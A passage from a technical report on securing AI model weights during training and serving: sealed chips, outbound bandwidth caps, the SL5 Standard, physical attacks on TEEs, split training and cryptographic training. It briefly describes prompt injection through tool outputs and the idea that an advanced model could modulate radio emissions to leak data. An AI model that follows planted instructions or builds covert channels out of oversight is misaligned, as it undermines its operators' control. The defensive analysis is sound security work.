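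Approving the weights is harder. Nobody can test 50 new versions a day and approve their hashes, so the servers would have to accept any update signed by an attested training program. The signature should also cover the update's place in the sequence, because flipping the same bits twice restores the old value, and a server that applied an update twice would undo it. Jiang and colleagues' system already numbers updates and discards duplicates to protect against network faults. In a sealed version, those checks would also have to withstand an attacker.

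The serving program also becomes harder to audit, because it may now have a legitimate reason to send weights out of the machine. *Checkpoint Engine* lets a new server fetch weights from servers that are already running, and Jiang and colleagues' system can restore a restarted server the same way. An auditor would have to verify that this function sends weights only to attested machines. It would be safer to leave the function out and have new servers load an encrypted copy from storage, even if they start more slowly.

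The serving machines may belong to another company. For example, Cursor had a partner, Fireworks AI, run the generation stage for Composer 2. Attestation suits this arrangement well.

Servers also send back more than text. In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences can cause the trainer and the server to route the same token to different experts, which disturbs training. Cursor's servers therefore send back a record of which experts they used for every token in every layer. With 60 layers, eight experts per layer and two bytes per expert, this adds 960 bytes to a token whose text takes about four. An output limit set for customer replies would be far too low for this data, so the data needs a separate encrypted channel to the training machines.

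### Agents that run code during training

Many training tasks now require the model to act as an agent that runs programs, searches files or browses the web. The model writes the programs itself, so nobody can review them before they run.

A language model produces only tokens and has no way to open the file that contains its weights. If the serving machine executes the model's commands, however, the resulting program may find the weights in memory or on disk. The solution is to run the tools elsewhere:

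1. The model outputs a command, for example to run a set of software tests.
2. The serving program sends the text of the command to a separate machine that has no weights.
3. That machine runs the command and returns the output as text.
4. The serving program adds the output to the model's prompt, and the model continues.

Cursor runs each task in its own virtual machine, and one cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them. The machines can reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks requests against a policy and removes sensitive headers. Cursor says the purpose is to limit effects on the outside world, but the same layout would also help protect weights.

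The traffic to the tools is small compared with the weight updates. The 64 serving groups fill 128 machines. If each machine produced 5,700 tokens per second, as in Asad and Grunseid's serving test, and sent all of its text to the tools, the total would be about 250 gigabytes a day, or around 0.03% of the traffic for six full updates. An attacker who controlled all of this output could still steal 2 terabytes of weights in eight days. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the model's reasoning inside the sealed area and sending only the commands to the tools. If the commands make up a tenth of the text, the theft would take about 80 days.

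Text returned by the tools is also a risk, because a web page or code library may contain instructions an attacker planted for the model. Since the run trains on the model's attempts, these instructions can also influence its later behavior. The SL5 Standard requires labs to screen all outside data but acknowledges that no method can yet reliably detect such content. Its air gap would also rule out live web browsing, so a lab that followed the standard would have to give its agents saved copies of web pages.

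### Post-training inside TEEs

Companies already offer fine-tuning inside TEEs. Workshop Labs, which adapts openly available models to its customers' private data, built its Silo system on Tinfoil's platform, which runs AI workloads in TEEs. Tinfoil (2026) explains that the training data enters the enclave encrypted, fine-tuning happens there, and the resulting weights never leave. Workshop Labs also runs its serving software on the platform, so the weights are sealed during both training and inference.

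Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, write that they measured post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking with Workshop Labs on several Hopper GPUs. This model belongs to Moonshot's trillion-parameter family, so it is about as large as the example model. The costs they publish are for two smaller models, each on a machine with eight GPUs:

| Model and GPUs | Training all weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, H200 | 18.0% of throughput lost | 32.3% |
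| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, B300 | 21.0% | 29.7% |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs less computation overall but loses a larger share of its performance to sealing, because each step does less computation and the fixed overhead of launching work and moving data takes up more of the step. That may also be why these losses are higher than the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured in training. Verma and Drean ran each setting only once. Tinfoil sells sealed computing, so it has little reason to exaggerate the losses.

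Silo protects customers from Workshop Labs and from whoever operates the machines. The original model is public, so the secrets are the customer's data and the weights trained on it. A frontier lab, by contrast, owns the secret weights and wants to protect them from outsiders and its own staff. The same hardware could serve both purposes, but the lab's engineers also write the code that runs inside the enclave. Rudolf Laine, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, praises Tinfoil's platform for allowing "fast deployment cycles," but at a frontier lab, somebody other than the engineers would have to approve each deployment.

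Nobody appears to have published a sealed reinforcement learning run with training and generation on separate machines, but existing measurements allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. For Kimi K2, generation took 87% of each step. If sealing made generation 3% slower and training 13% slower, as in Asad and Grunseid's better results, each step would take about 4% longer. Verma and Drean found that throughput under heavy load fell by around 30% when the serving software was not adapted to confidential mode. Combined with their 21% loss in training, this would make each step about 40% longer.

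The real overhead could be even higher, because generation ends with only a few long attempts still running, and sealed serving is least efficient under such light loads. Verma and Drean found that sealing more than doubled the delay between tokens when unadapted software handled a single request.

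## Sealing the training site and limiting what can leave it

The designs so far seal the chips and the links between them, and nobody has yet shown one working at the scale of a frontier training run. An owner can also seal the training site by keeping the weights in a guarded building with no internet connection, where the only line out is too slow to transfer them in a useful time. The size of the weights makes them awkward to keep inside a device, but it helps here because larger files take longer to transfer.

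The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most developed public plan of this kind. It would also have labs seal the chips, but most of it concerns the site around them.

### Who wrote the standard, and for when

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1, a "preliminary draft", in March 2026, and no later version appears to be public. The authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a machine-security specialist listed only as Guy. The group is a project of a nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

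The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, a former CISO of Google DeepMind, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They also state that being listed does not mean endorsement. The contributors include executives of Tinfoil and Irregular, companies that sell or design some of the technology discussed.

The draft is meant to prepare labs to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, rather than now, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is a supplement to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, and leaves many values for each lab to fill in.

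### One network inside another

The draft divides a lab's protected systems into two areas and puts a waiting room in front of them:

| Area | What it holds | What may run there | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data arriving from outside | Screening for malicious content | Passes on only what clears screening |
| SL5 Network | Research machines, offices, less dangerous models | Unreviewed experiments, in confined environments | None to the outside world; encrypted lines between the lab's own sites |
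| Weight Enclave | The protected models and everything that reads their weights | Signed code only | A capped outbound link to the SL5 Network |

Each Weight Enclave must fit inside one facility. A lab may build several, but it may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the capped link travels on encrypted physical media, under guard.

Inside the enclave, the accelerators must encrypt all traffic between chips and verify one another's identity without relying on the host machine. Traffic between sites in the wider network passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

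Researchers can work quickly on the wider network. An AI model in the enclave can design an experiment and send the plan to that network, where a weaker model carries it out on machines that hold no protected weights.

### The arithmetic of an outbound cap

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed in 2024 that companies limit uploads from the data centers that hold their weights. The calculation behind the idea is simple:

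time to steal = size of the stolen copy ÷ outbound speed

At 1 megabyte per second, the example model's 2 terabytes would take 23 days to copy out. That rate is 8 megabits per second, slower than the Ethernet cards of the 1980s, so the hardware that enforces the limit doesn't need to be advanced. The limit should be in hardware because an intruder who controls a software limit can raise it. The SL5 Standard therefore requires a physical cap, so that the limit holds even if every alarm fails.

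A thief can compress the weights before taking them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to retrain a model afterward could shrink it about 16-fold with little loss, although they demonstrated this on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

| Copy of the example model | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Cap that would make the theft last a year |
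|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 23 days | 63 KB/s |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 32 KB/s |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 16 KB/s |
| 16-fold compression | 125 GB | 1.4 days | 4 KB/s |

A cap that looks safe for the full file is therefore weak against a determined thief, and 1 megabyte per second is probably too loose for a model of this size. The draft sets no figure, but tells labs to base the limit on the model's size and the attacker they expect. It lists the right threshold as an open question.

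Like a limit on serving output, the cap has to apply to all copies of the weights together. The weights keep changing during training, but this protects them less than one might expect, because a thief can send out a saved checkpoint. If he spent 23 days copying the live weights instead, he would end up with pieces from different training steps.

Other measures make each outgoing byte harder to misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats for outbound traffic and a rule that inference servers may send messages only in response to incoming requests. An intruder inside could then send data out only if an accomplice outside requested it.

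### Which work fits through the link

The draft states openly that the whole scheme depends on the protected weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, it calls for other controls. The assumption holds only for some kinds of work.

Pretraining fits easily under the outbound cap if checkpoints are stored inside the enclave. The layer statistics described earlier come to 4.8 kilobytes per step, and with a step every 8.5 seconds they need less than 600 bytes per second. The cap does not restrict training text, which flows inward. Saving a 12-terabyte checkpoint every 2.2 hours, however, averages 1.5 gigabytes per second, which is 1,500 times the cap. Any backup kept in another city would have to be taken there by truck.

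Reinforcement learning is closer to the limit because of the signed-code rule. The programs an agent writes are unsigned, so they have to run outside the enclave, and every command crosses the boundary. The 128 serving machines in the earlier example produce about 2.9 megabytes of text per second, three times the cap. Keeping the model's reasoning inside, as before, reduces this to 0.3 megabytes per second. The SL5 Standard suggests the same remedy for ordinary replies. But text composed by the model would still take up a third of the capped link's capacity, and stolen data could easily be hidden in it.

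Interpretability research fails the test if researchers want the raw data on their own machines. With 60 layers and 7,000 16-bit numbers per layer, the activations for one token fill 840 kilobytes, so the link can carry roughly one token per second. Exporting the activations from a modest study of a million tokens would take almost ten days. Researchers therefore have to run the analysis inside the site and export only charts and summaries. The ban on interactive coding would slow this work, as it slows debugging.

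The last case is a finished model on its way to customers. The weights themselves then have to leave, so the assumption cannot hold. They can be transported on one set of encrypted drives per serving site, since drives holding 2 terabytes fit in a coat pocket. But the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts and supports only internal use, so a company that wants to sell the model must put a copy somewhere less protected. Sealed serving hardware would then have to protect that copy.

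Text for customers could in principle fit through a much narrower link than it uses today. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite its answers more concisely, then used a second model to help compress them. Together these steps reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. For 400 serving machines, that would cut traffic from 9.2 megabytes per second to about 280 kilobytes per second and increase the time needed to leak 2 terabytes from two and a half days to 84 days.

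In a more extreme method, a small model solves a problem, sends a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revises it using the answers, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's machine. This recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. But much of the gain came from the small model revising its own work. With the large model answering the questions, the small model fixed 23% of the mistakes that the large model could have avoided on a set of school mathematics problems. It fixed 19% when it answered the questions itself. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better answering its own questions. Compressing whole answers looks more useful for a site that wants a tighter cap.

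### Training at two sites

Companies increasingly want to train one model in several places, because a single site may not have enough power. Ordinary training across two sites would require each site to send the other its gradient at every step. For the example model, that would be 2 terabytes every 8.5 seconds, or 235 gigabytes per second.

Raising the cap doesn't help, because a gradient is as large as the model. Any link that can carry a full gradient in an hour can carry a full copy of the weights in the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers capping the links between small groups of chips as a way to enforce a treaty. It suggests that a ten-hour wait for gradients might be enough to deter a developer from training across groups, but a link of that speed would still let a thief copy the model in ten hours.

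Several groups of researchers have worked on training with much rarer communication, for reasons unrelated to security. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy for hundreds of steps, on different text.
2. Each site subtracts the shared starting weights from its current ones.
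3. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
4. They apply the average to the shared starting weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and one site moves it to 0.520 and the other to 0.510. The average change is 0.015, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 0.515. DiLoCo also adds momentum from earlier rounds. With eight groups of machines and an exchange every 500 steps, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, though their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

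Two papers from Google researchers in 2025 strengthened the case. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and compresses the differences to 4 bits each. Zachary Charles and colleagues studied how DiLoCo scales and found that well-tuned DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow. The table applies these methods to the example model, with 1,024 GPUs at each site and the step times worked out earlier.

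| Exchange between two sites | Mixture of experts, 8.5 s per step | Dense model, 170 s per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 235 GB/s | 12 GB/s |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit | 470 MB/s | 24 MB/s |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 118 MB/s | 5.9 MB/s |

Even the lowest of these rates is six times the cap of 1 megabyte per second.

With sparser methods, an update may no longer need to be about as large as the model. SparseLoCo, from 2025, sends only the largest 1 to 3% of the differences and stores each in 2 bits. In 2026 the Covenant project used it to pretrain a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. If 2% of the example model's values took 12 bits each, including their positions, one exchange would total 30 gigabytes, which could cross a 1-megabyte-per-second link in about eight hours. But the published tests exchange updates far more often than once a day. Even a link just fast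 enough for one such exchange a day would let out a 4-bit copy of the model in 17 days.

The SL5 Standard offers a speculative idea for reinforcement learning, which is to synchronize copies of the model daily by encrypted drive. The amount of data is manageable, but the copies could drift too far apart between deliveries. How far they drift depends more on the number of training steps in a day than on the hours that pass.

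With one exchange a day, the dense example model would complete about 500 steps at each site between exchanges, the same interval DiLoCo used. The mixture of experts would complete about 10,000. Douillard and colleagues tested intervals of up to 2,000 steps and found that quality declined as the intervals grew. Daily exchanges would therefore risk lower quality in a fast pretraining run, and adding GPUs at each site would increase that risk because more steps would pass between exchanges.

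Reinforcement learning has far fewer steps than pretraining. At the 6 to 50 steps a day estimated earlier, daily deliveries would be well within the intervals that work in pretraining. Each site would need its own training and serving machines, so that its servers always had fresh weights from the same site. The drafters seem to have picked the right kind of training for their example, though DiLoCo's main results come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning could be less tolerant of long intervals.

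Transport takes time as well. If the drives spend eight hours on the road and both sites wait for them, the company loses a third of its computing. Training can continue during the trip, as in Streaming DiLoCo, but the update is then eight hours old when it arrives. Every additional site holds a complete copy of the weights, so it needs the same walls, guards and vetted staff as the first.

The drafters leave open whether any long-distance line can be safe from a state, even behind two encryption devices, and invite proposals for training that could work with physical media alone.

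### Why sealed chips still need a guarded building

NVIDIA does not offer its TEE as a substitute for the expensive building, because the TEE is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, two groups of academics showed that this is a serious limitation.

Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. It behaves normally while the machine starts up and later redirects the processor's reads and writes. They used it to break the protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's confidential virtual machines on servers with DDR4 memory.

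The second attack, TEE.fail, came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. It read traffic to and from the newer DDR5 memory without altering it, using equipment costing less than $1,000. These processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, and patterns in that text were enough to recover secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine pass for a sealed one, and a key service that accepts the attestation will send that machine the key to the weights.

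Neither attack reads GPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson explain in their draft guide for NIST that this memory shares a package with the accelerator, so inserting a device between them is harder than inserting one into a memory slot. But the SL5 Standard notes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor. An attacker who can forge or break that TEE therefore undermines the GPU's protections too.

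Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Customers must therefore keep strangers away from the machines themselves. Both attacks require someone to open the server and attach equipment, which a guard, a locked rack and a second person in the room make much harder. The attacks are a serious risk to weights on rented machines in several countries, but less of a risk in a building where nobody works alone.

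In 2026 the SL5 drafters addressed this weakness with a requirement for chipmakers. Accelerators in a Weight Enclave must resist tampering wherever data exists in readable form, including the computing cores and the memory, and may have to erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion. Labs must also inspect a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The drafters acknowledge that current products fall short and that such features take years to develop, and they leave open whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

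The building has to block signals as well as people, because a cap on outbound data does little if data can also leave through a channel nobody is measuring. Electronics give off faint radio waves that can reveal what they are processing, and the draft raises the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately modulate those waves to communicate. It calls for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, inside shielded rooms with no wireless devices.

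Physical security in turn depends on encrypted links and attested chips. Guards can't stop an intruder who has taken over a server through its software, or a technician with permission to be there, but these measures limit what either of them can read.

### What developers and NIST have done

Most public information about outbound caps in practice comes from Anthropic. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures that also included two-person approval for access to weights. The company did not publish the limit. At that stage, the controls worked partly by detecting unusual traffic, which security systems would then block. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems. It also reported that setting limits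 had a side benefit, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed more ambitious projects that it might try. The list, preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), included a study of confidential computing for all model research and development, a system in which even researchers would reach models only through a programming interface, and a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. By April, Anthropic had chosen the mock-up and a way to verify which weights produced a given output, so it tried sealing the site before sealing every chip.

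In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But in October it reported a working prototype, an inventory of the controls it would need, and plans to deploy isolated inference systems "in the near future." It had also begun to put some of the controls into production.

The announcement covers inference, which needs less outside contact than research does, and includes no commitment to isolate training. The prototype also left out most of the physical security. Anthropic added data center security to its goals the same month because it was building more of its own data centers. It set a target of July 2027 for a broad set of improvements.

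A company can only seal a site that it controls. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must also cover such teams at the cloud companies that host its models, whose staff have physical access to the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that, to their knowledge, the company's protections did cover people with physical access at its partners, though outsiders cannot verify this.

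Google DeepMind researchers have recommended similar measures but have not reported whether the company uses them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends hardening a model's environment from pretraining onward, including by detecting weights stored in the wrong place, and letting other software reach the model only through a narrow interface.

Government guidance is still in draft. Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239 was open for public comment from July to September 2026. It treats an AI data center as a kind of scientific supercomputer and divides it into computing, storage, access and management zones. A training cluster sits in the computing zone, and outside traffic must pass through the access zone.

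The draft covers outbound caps in one sentence, noting that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of traffic in and out. The same paragraph describes dedicated machines for moving data quickly between the data center and outside storage. Limiting traffic conflicts with moving data quickly, and the draft gives neither a way to choose between them nor a figure for the cap.

The draft identifies training across several data centers as a separate threat, because the connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure where attackers can intercept traffic. Its example is Microsoft, which links its sites with dedicated fiber so that they can train together almost in real time. This is nearly the opposite of a daily delivery of drives. The draft leaves buildings, power systems, supply chains and staff to separate work, so a company could not rely on it alone to seal a site.

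The Foundation for American Innovation found in February 2026 that widely used security standards do not suit training clusters. The standards rely on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a cluster stays inside it. They also don't cover checkpoints in enough detail and, outside classified sites, rarely require protection against stray signals. The foundation recommended adapting SP 800-53 to AI, and the SL5 drafters did so a few weeks later.

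### Cost, speed and staff

One objection is that few companies would pay for a building this secure. The rooms need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, and normally have no windows. Every entrance has double doors that admit one person at a time. Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside, and they must escort every other visitor. With nine failures a day on a 10,000-GPU cluster, some of which need new parts, repairs would keep several escorts busy around the clock.

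The draft gives no estimate of the total. It argues that construction cannot wait until a threat becomes urgent, and that a lab can limit the strictest rules to its most dangerous models. It leaves open whether racks need the full shielding.

Researchers are likely to mind the loss of speed more than the expense. The wider network is meant to spare most of them this slowdown, but like the stand-in models used for debugging, it does little for those who need to study the protected model itself. Anthropic says it built its prototype mainly to measure the effect on productivity, so evidence should be available soon. It has not published the results, but its decision to go ahead with isolated inference suggests that isolating inference, at least, was tolerable.

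Vetting staff may be the hardest of the three. The SL5 Standard sorts every job into five levels and rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months, using a private version of the US government's security clearance form. A company can call references and search public records, but it cannot consult intelligence files, and the attacker at this level has had decades to place people. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the draft standard proposes. How to screen foreign citizens, who make up much of the field, is unresolved.

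The drafters concede most of this. They rely on rules that require two people for any sensitive action, so that one bad hire can't take one alone, and say that labs may need help from the government. Nevo's proposed national program would provide that help, with personnel and facility security as two of its five parts. Two-person rules are an obstacle for a lone spy but would be less effective against a state that placed several.

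A lab that accepted every requirement might still meet them too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. The draft's target is 2028 or 2029, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects that labs on their current course will automate research before they reach level 5.

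## Training when no single party holds the weights

A guarded building still holds the complete model in readable form, and the owner has to trust somebody inside. Some designs avoid this by never assembling the model in one place. One divides the layers among independent participants and keeps changing the pieces, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. This adds little overhead but fails if too many participants collude. Cryptographic methods can also compute on weights that no machine can read, but this is thousands of times slower than ordinary training.

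### Pieces that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Pluralis Research for strangers who train a model together over the internet. If any of them could leave with the finished weights, the group could not recover its costs by charging for access. Each participant therefore gets only one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes activations to whoever holds the next stage.

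Splitting the model is not enough, because an attacker can leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage until he has them all. The participants therefore keep changing the weights on both sides of each boundary. Suppose that one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 5, so that the model multiplies by 15:

1. The first participant picks a random number, 2, and sends it to the second.
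2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and gets 6. The second divides by 2 and gets 2.5. The model still multiplies by 15, and both delete the 2.
3. Later they do the same with 4. The weights become 24 and 0.625, and the product is still 15.

A thief who stole the 6 and later the 0.625 has a model that multiplies by 3.75. To correct it, he needs the 4, which nobody kept.

In a real model the weights form matrices, and a random invertible matrix T replaces the random number:

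last matrix of one stage: V becomes V × T

first matrix of the next stage: U becomes T⁻¹ × U

Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them, so rounding errors grow slowly. A participant who is present for a change knows the one matrix used in it, so newcomers must wait for two changes before joining.

Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, suit this method. Their skip connections add each layer's input to its output, which ties every stage to the changes at both of its ends. A thief therefore needs copies of all the stages from almost the same moment. Long and colleagues trained with the Muon optimizer instead of Adam, because Adam's second average holds squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, which the software needs to convert the average after a change.

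### What the changes cost, and what a thief would pay

The tests trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 1.9 billion tokens of text. With orthogonal matrices, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. One change every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

For serving, Long and colleagues report 3% more delay and 10% more memory use on a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose weights changed every 30 seconds. They report that a change takes 0.05 seconds, which is only about 0.2% of each 30-second interval, so the 3% presumably counts a separate change for each of the model's 16 layers. In all the tests, they simulated the participants on a single machine. Pluralis has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the public internet, but the paper does not say that this run used the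 changing weights.

To estimate what stolen pieces are worth, the researchers assembled the Llama model from layers taken at different times. At first it predicted text no better than a model with random weights. They then retrained it and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%. If those shares held for a $200 million model, the thief would save between $40 million and $80 million.

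A thief might need less compute if they froze the stolen weights and learned only the missing matrices between layers. This model has 15 such matrices with about 4.2 million entries each, or 63 million in total, a twentieth of the model. Long and colleagues do not report trying this, but they show that a thief who saw the same input pass a boundary at both times could calculate the missing matrix directly. They consider this impractical because participants do not choose the inputs, and because the system could detect anyone who sent false activations to force a match.

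A model that started from public weights would be easier to reassemble. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes how an attacker can estimate a hidden rotation by comparing the rotated weights with the public originals. Reinforcement learning changes weights only slightly, so the comparison should still work well after a public model has been trained with it.

### How many participants may collude

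Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines. A thief has to obtain every stage within three consecutive changes. If he controls a share p of the machines, and the group runs R copies of a model with S stages, his chance in any one such window is

chance = (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S

The table applies this to 10 copies of a model with 20 stages that changes every 30 seconds, which gives him about a million windows a year.

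| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance of getting the whole model within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 2 in a million |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | Practically certain |

An honest majority is therefore far from enough, and more copies make the problem worse. With 70 copies, as in ByteDance's 405-billion-parameter run, the attacker would reach the 14% risk with 0.3% of the machines. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it assigns machines to random stages at every change. A real system would leave each machine at its stage, which makes it harder for an attacker to collect the other stages.

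### When one company owns every machine

The assumption that no single party holds the weights fails inside a frontier lab, because the lab's own administrators control all of its machines. Anyone who can read the whole cluster can copy every stage between two changes, and the copied stages will fit together. A checkpoint that saves all the stages at one moment is also a complete model.

The lab could try to make the stages independent by giving each one its own administrators and encrypting each part of a checkpoint with a key that a different team holds. But one scheduler usually starts jobs on the whole cluster, and one login system controls access to it. An intruder who took over either could reach every stage. The lab would also have to give up fully sharded training, because that method sends all the layers to every GPU.

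Changing the weights would still hinder a thief who collects pieces slowly, such as a technician who removes one server a month or an intruder who sends live weights out through a capped link. The method might work best with TEEs. If each stage ran in its own TEE and an attacker could break only one at a time, each piece he stole would soon stop working with the others. Nobody appears to have tested this.

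### Multiplying numbers that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without the key. In a toy version with the secret key 1,001, the owner encrypts a digit by adding a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,001. She decrypts the result by dividing it by 1,001 and taking the last digit of the remainder.

1. She encrypts 3 as 3 + 10 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,018, and 2 as 2 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,029.
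2. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers and gets 35,271,522.
3. She divides by 1,001. The remainder is 286, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

The remainders were 13 and 22 before the multiplication and 286 after it. If the server multiplied by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder would have to be 3,718. That is larger than the key, so the result would decrypt to 5 instead of 8. Real schemes use much larger numbers but also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) explains the remedy, bootstrapping, which is a slow operation that refreshes an encrypted number so that the calculation can continue. These schemes essentially offer only addition and multiplication, so a developer has to approximate the network's other functions with polynomials.

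Multi-party computation (MPC) splits each number into random shares that reveal nothing separately. Counting in remainders of 100, one company could hold 62 and another 45 as their shares of a weight of 7. To add two hidden numbers, each company adds its own shares. Multiplication needs some preparation, which *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes. To multiply a hidden 7 by a hidden 5:

1. A dealer picks two random numbers, 3 and 4, and gives each company shares of them and of their product, 12.
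2. The companies jointly reveal two differences, 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1. Because the 3 and the 4 are random and secret, the differences reveal nothing about the 7 and the 5.
3. Each company computes its share of 12 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 1, which is 35.

Every multiplication of two hidden numbers uses up new random numbers and requires the companies to exchange messages.

### The largest models trained this way

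Researchers have trained only tiny networks from scratch under homomorphic encryption. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) describes training one with 6,784 weights to recognize handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a GPU. Accuracy was 90.35%, compared with 90.41% without encryption. The unencrypted calculation needs about two billion operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second, so encryption made training at least 3,000 times slower.

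Larger models appear in work on fine-tuning, but their weights are often public. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters. They encrypted the customer's data and gradients, but the machines doing most of the computation could read the base model.

MPC has handled larger secret models. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that each step of fine-tuning all of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, took roughly 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. These figures are not quite consistent, because the network it describes would need more than 20 minutes to carry that much data, even using both directions at once. The backward pass and the optimizer took 73% of the time.

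*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to one minute and 26 gigabytes for a batch of 32 short sentences. It kept the base model public and trained only a LoRA adapter, which has about 131,000 weights, going by the paper's settings. Updating the adapter took 3.3 gigabytes per step, or 25 kilobytes per weight. At that rate, updating the example model once would take 25 petabytes, not counting the forward and backward passes.

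Even serving a model with multi-party computation (MPC) is slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first MPC system to run a model with 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes per token.

### What a 90-day run would take

*CryptGPU* (2021) estimated that training under MPC was roughly 2,000 times slower than ordinary training on a GPU. The estimate comes from image-recognition networks. Protocols have improved since then, but language models contain operations that are especially slow under MPC.

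*The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates that training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters under homomorphic encryption would take 4,455 seconds per example on an H200 GPU, extrapolating from a small encrypted transformer. If an example has 500 tokens and the GPU normally performs 400 trillion operations per second, ordinary training would take about 0.013 seconds per example, so encryption would make training roughly 350,000 times slower.

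| Design | A 90-day run would take | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Split training with changing weights | 91 days | Nearly all participants, not to collude |
| TEEs | 102 days | The chipmaker, the approved code and the guards |
| MPC | About 490 years | The other companies and the dealer, not to collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | About 86,000 years | Whoever holds the key |

The TEE row uses the 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs, so training on a full cluster could take longer than the row shows. A company could shorten the MPC run by using 2,000 times as many chips, but a $200 million run would then cost $400 billion.

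When one company owns every machine, MPC has the same weakness as split training, because an administrator who can read both sets of shares can add them together to recover the weights. A lab would need a partner that it trusted not to collude. Most of these systems also assume that each party follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. A state that had broken into one of the parties could deviate from the protocol, and protecting against that adds still more overhead.

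With homomorphic encryption, a developer could guard a key, which could sit in an HSM, instead of 2 terabytes of weights. But the HSM would have to decrypt something, such as the loss during training or the replies to users, and an encrypted weight looks just like an encrypted loss. An attacker could send it encrypted weights as if they were losses and get them back decrypted, much like the attack on PKCS#11. To prevent this, the HSM would need proof of which calculation produced each number. Mihara's system does not provide this proof because it assumes the server is honest.

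### Whether engineers can still inspect a run

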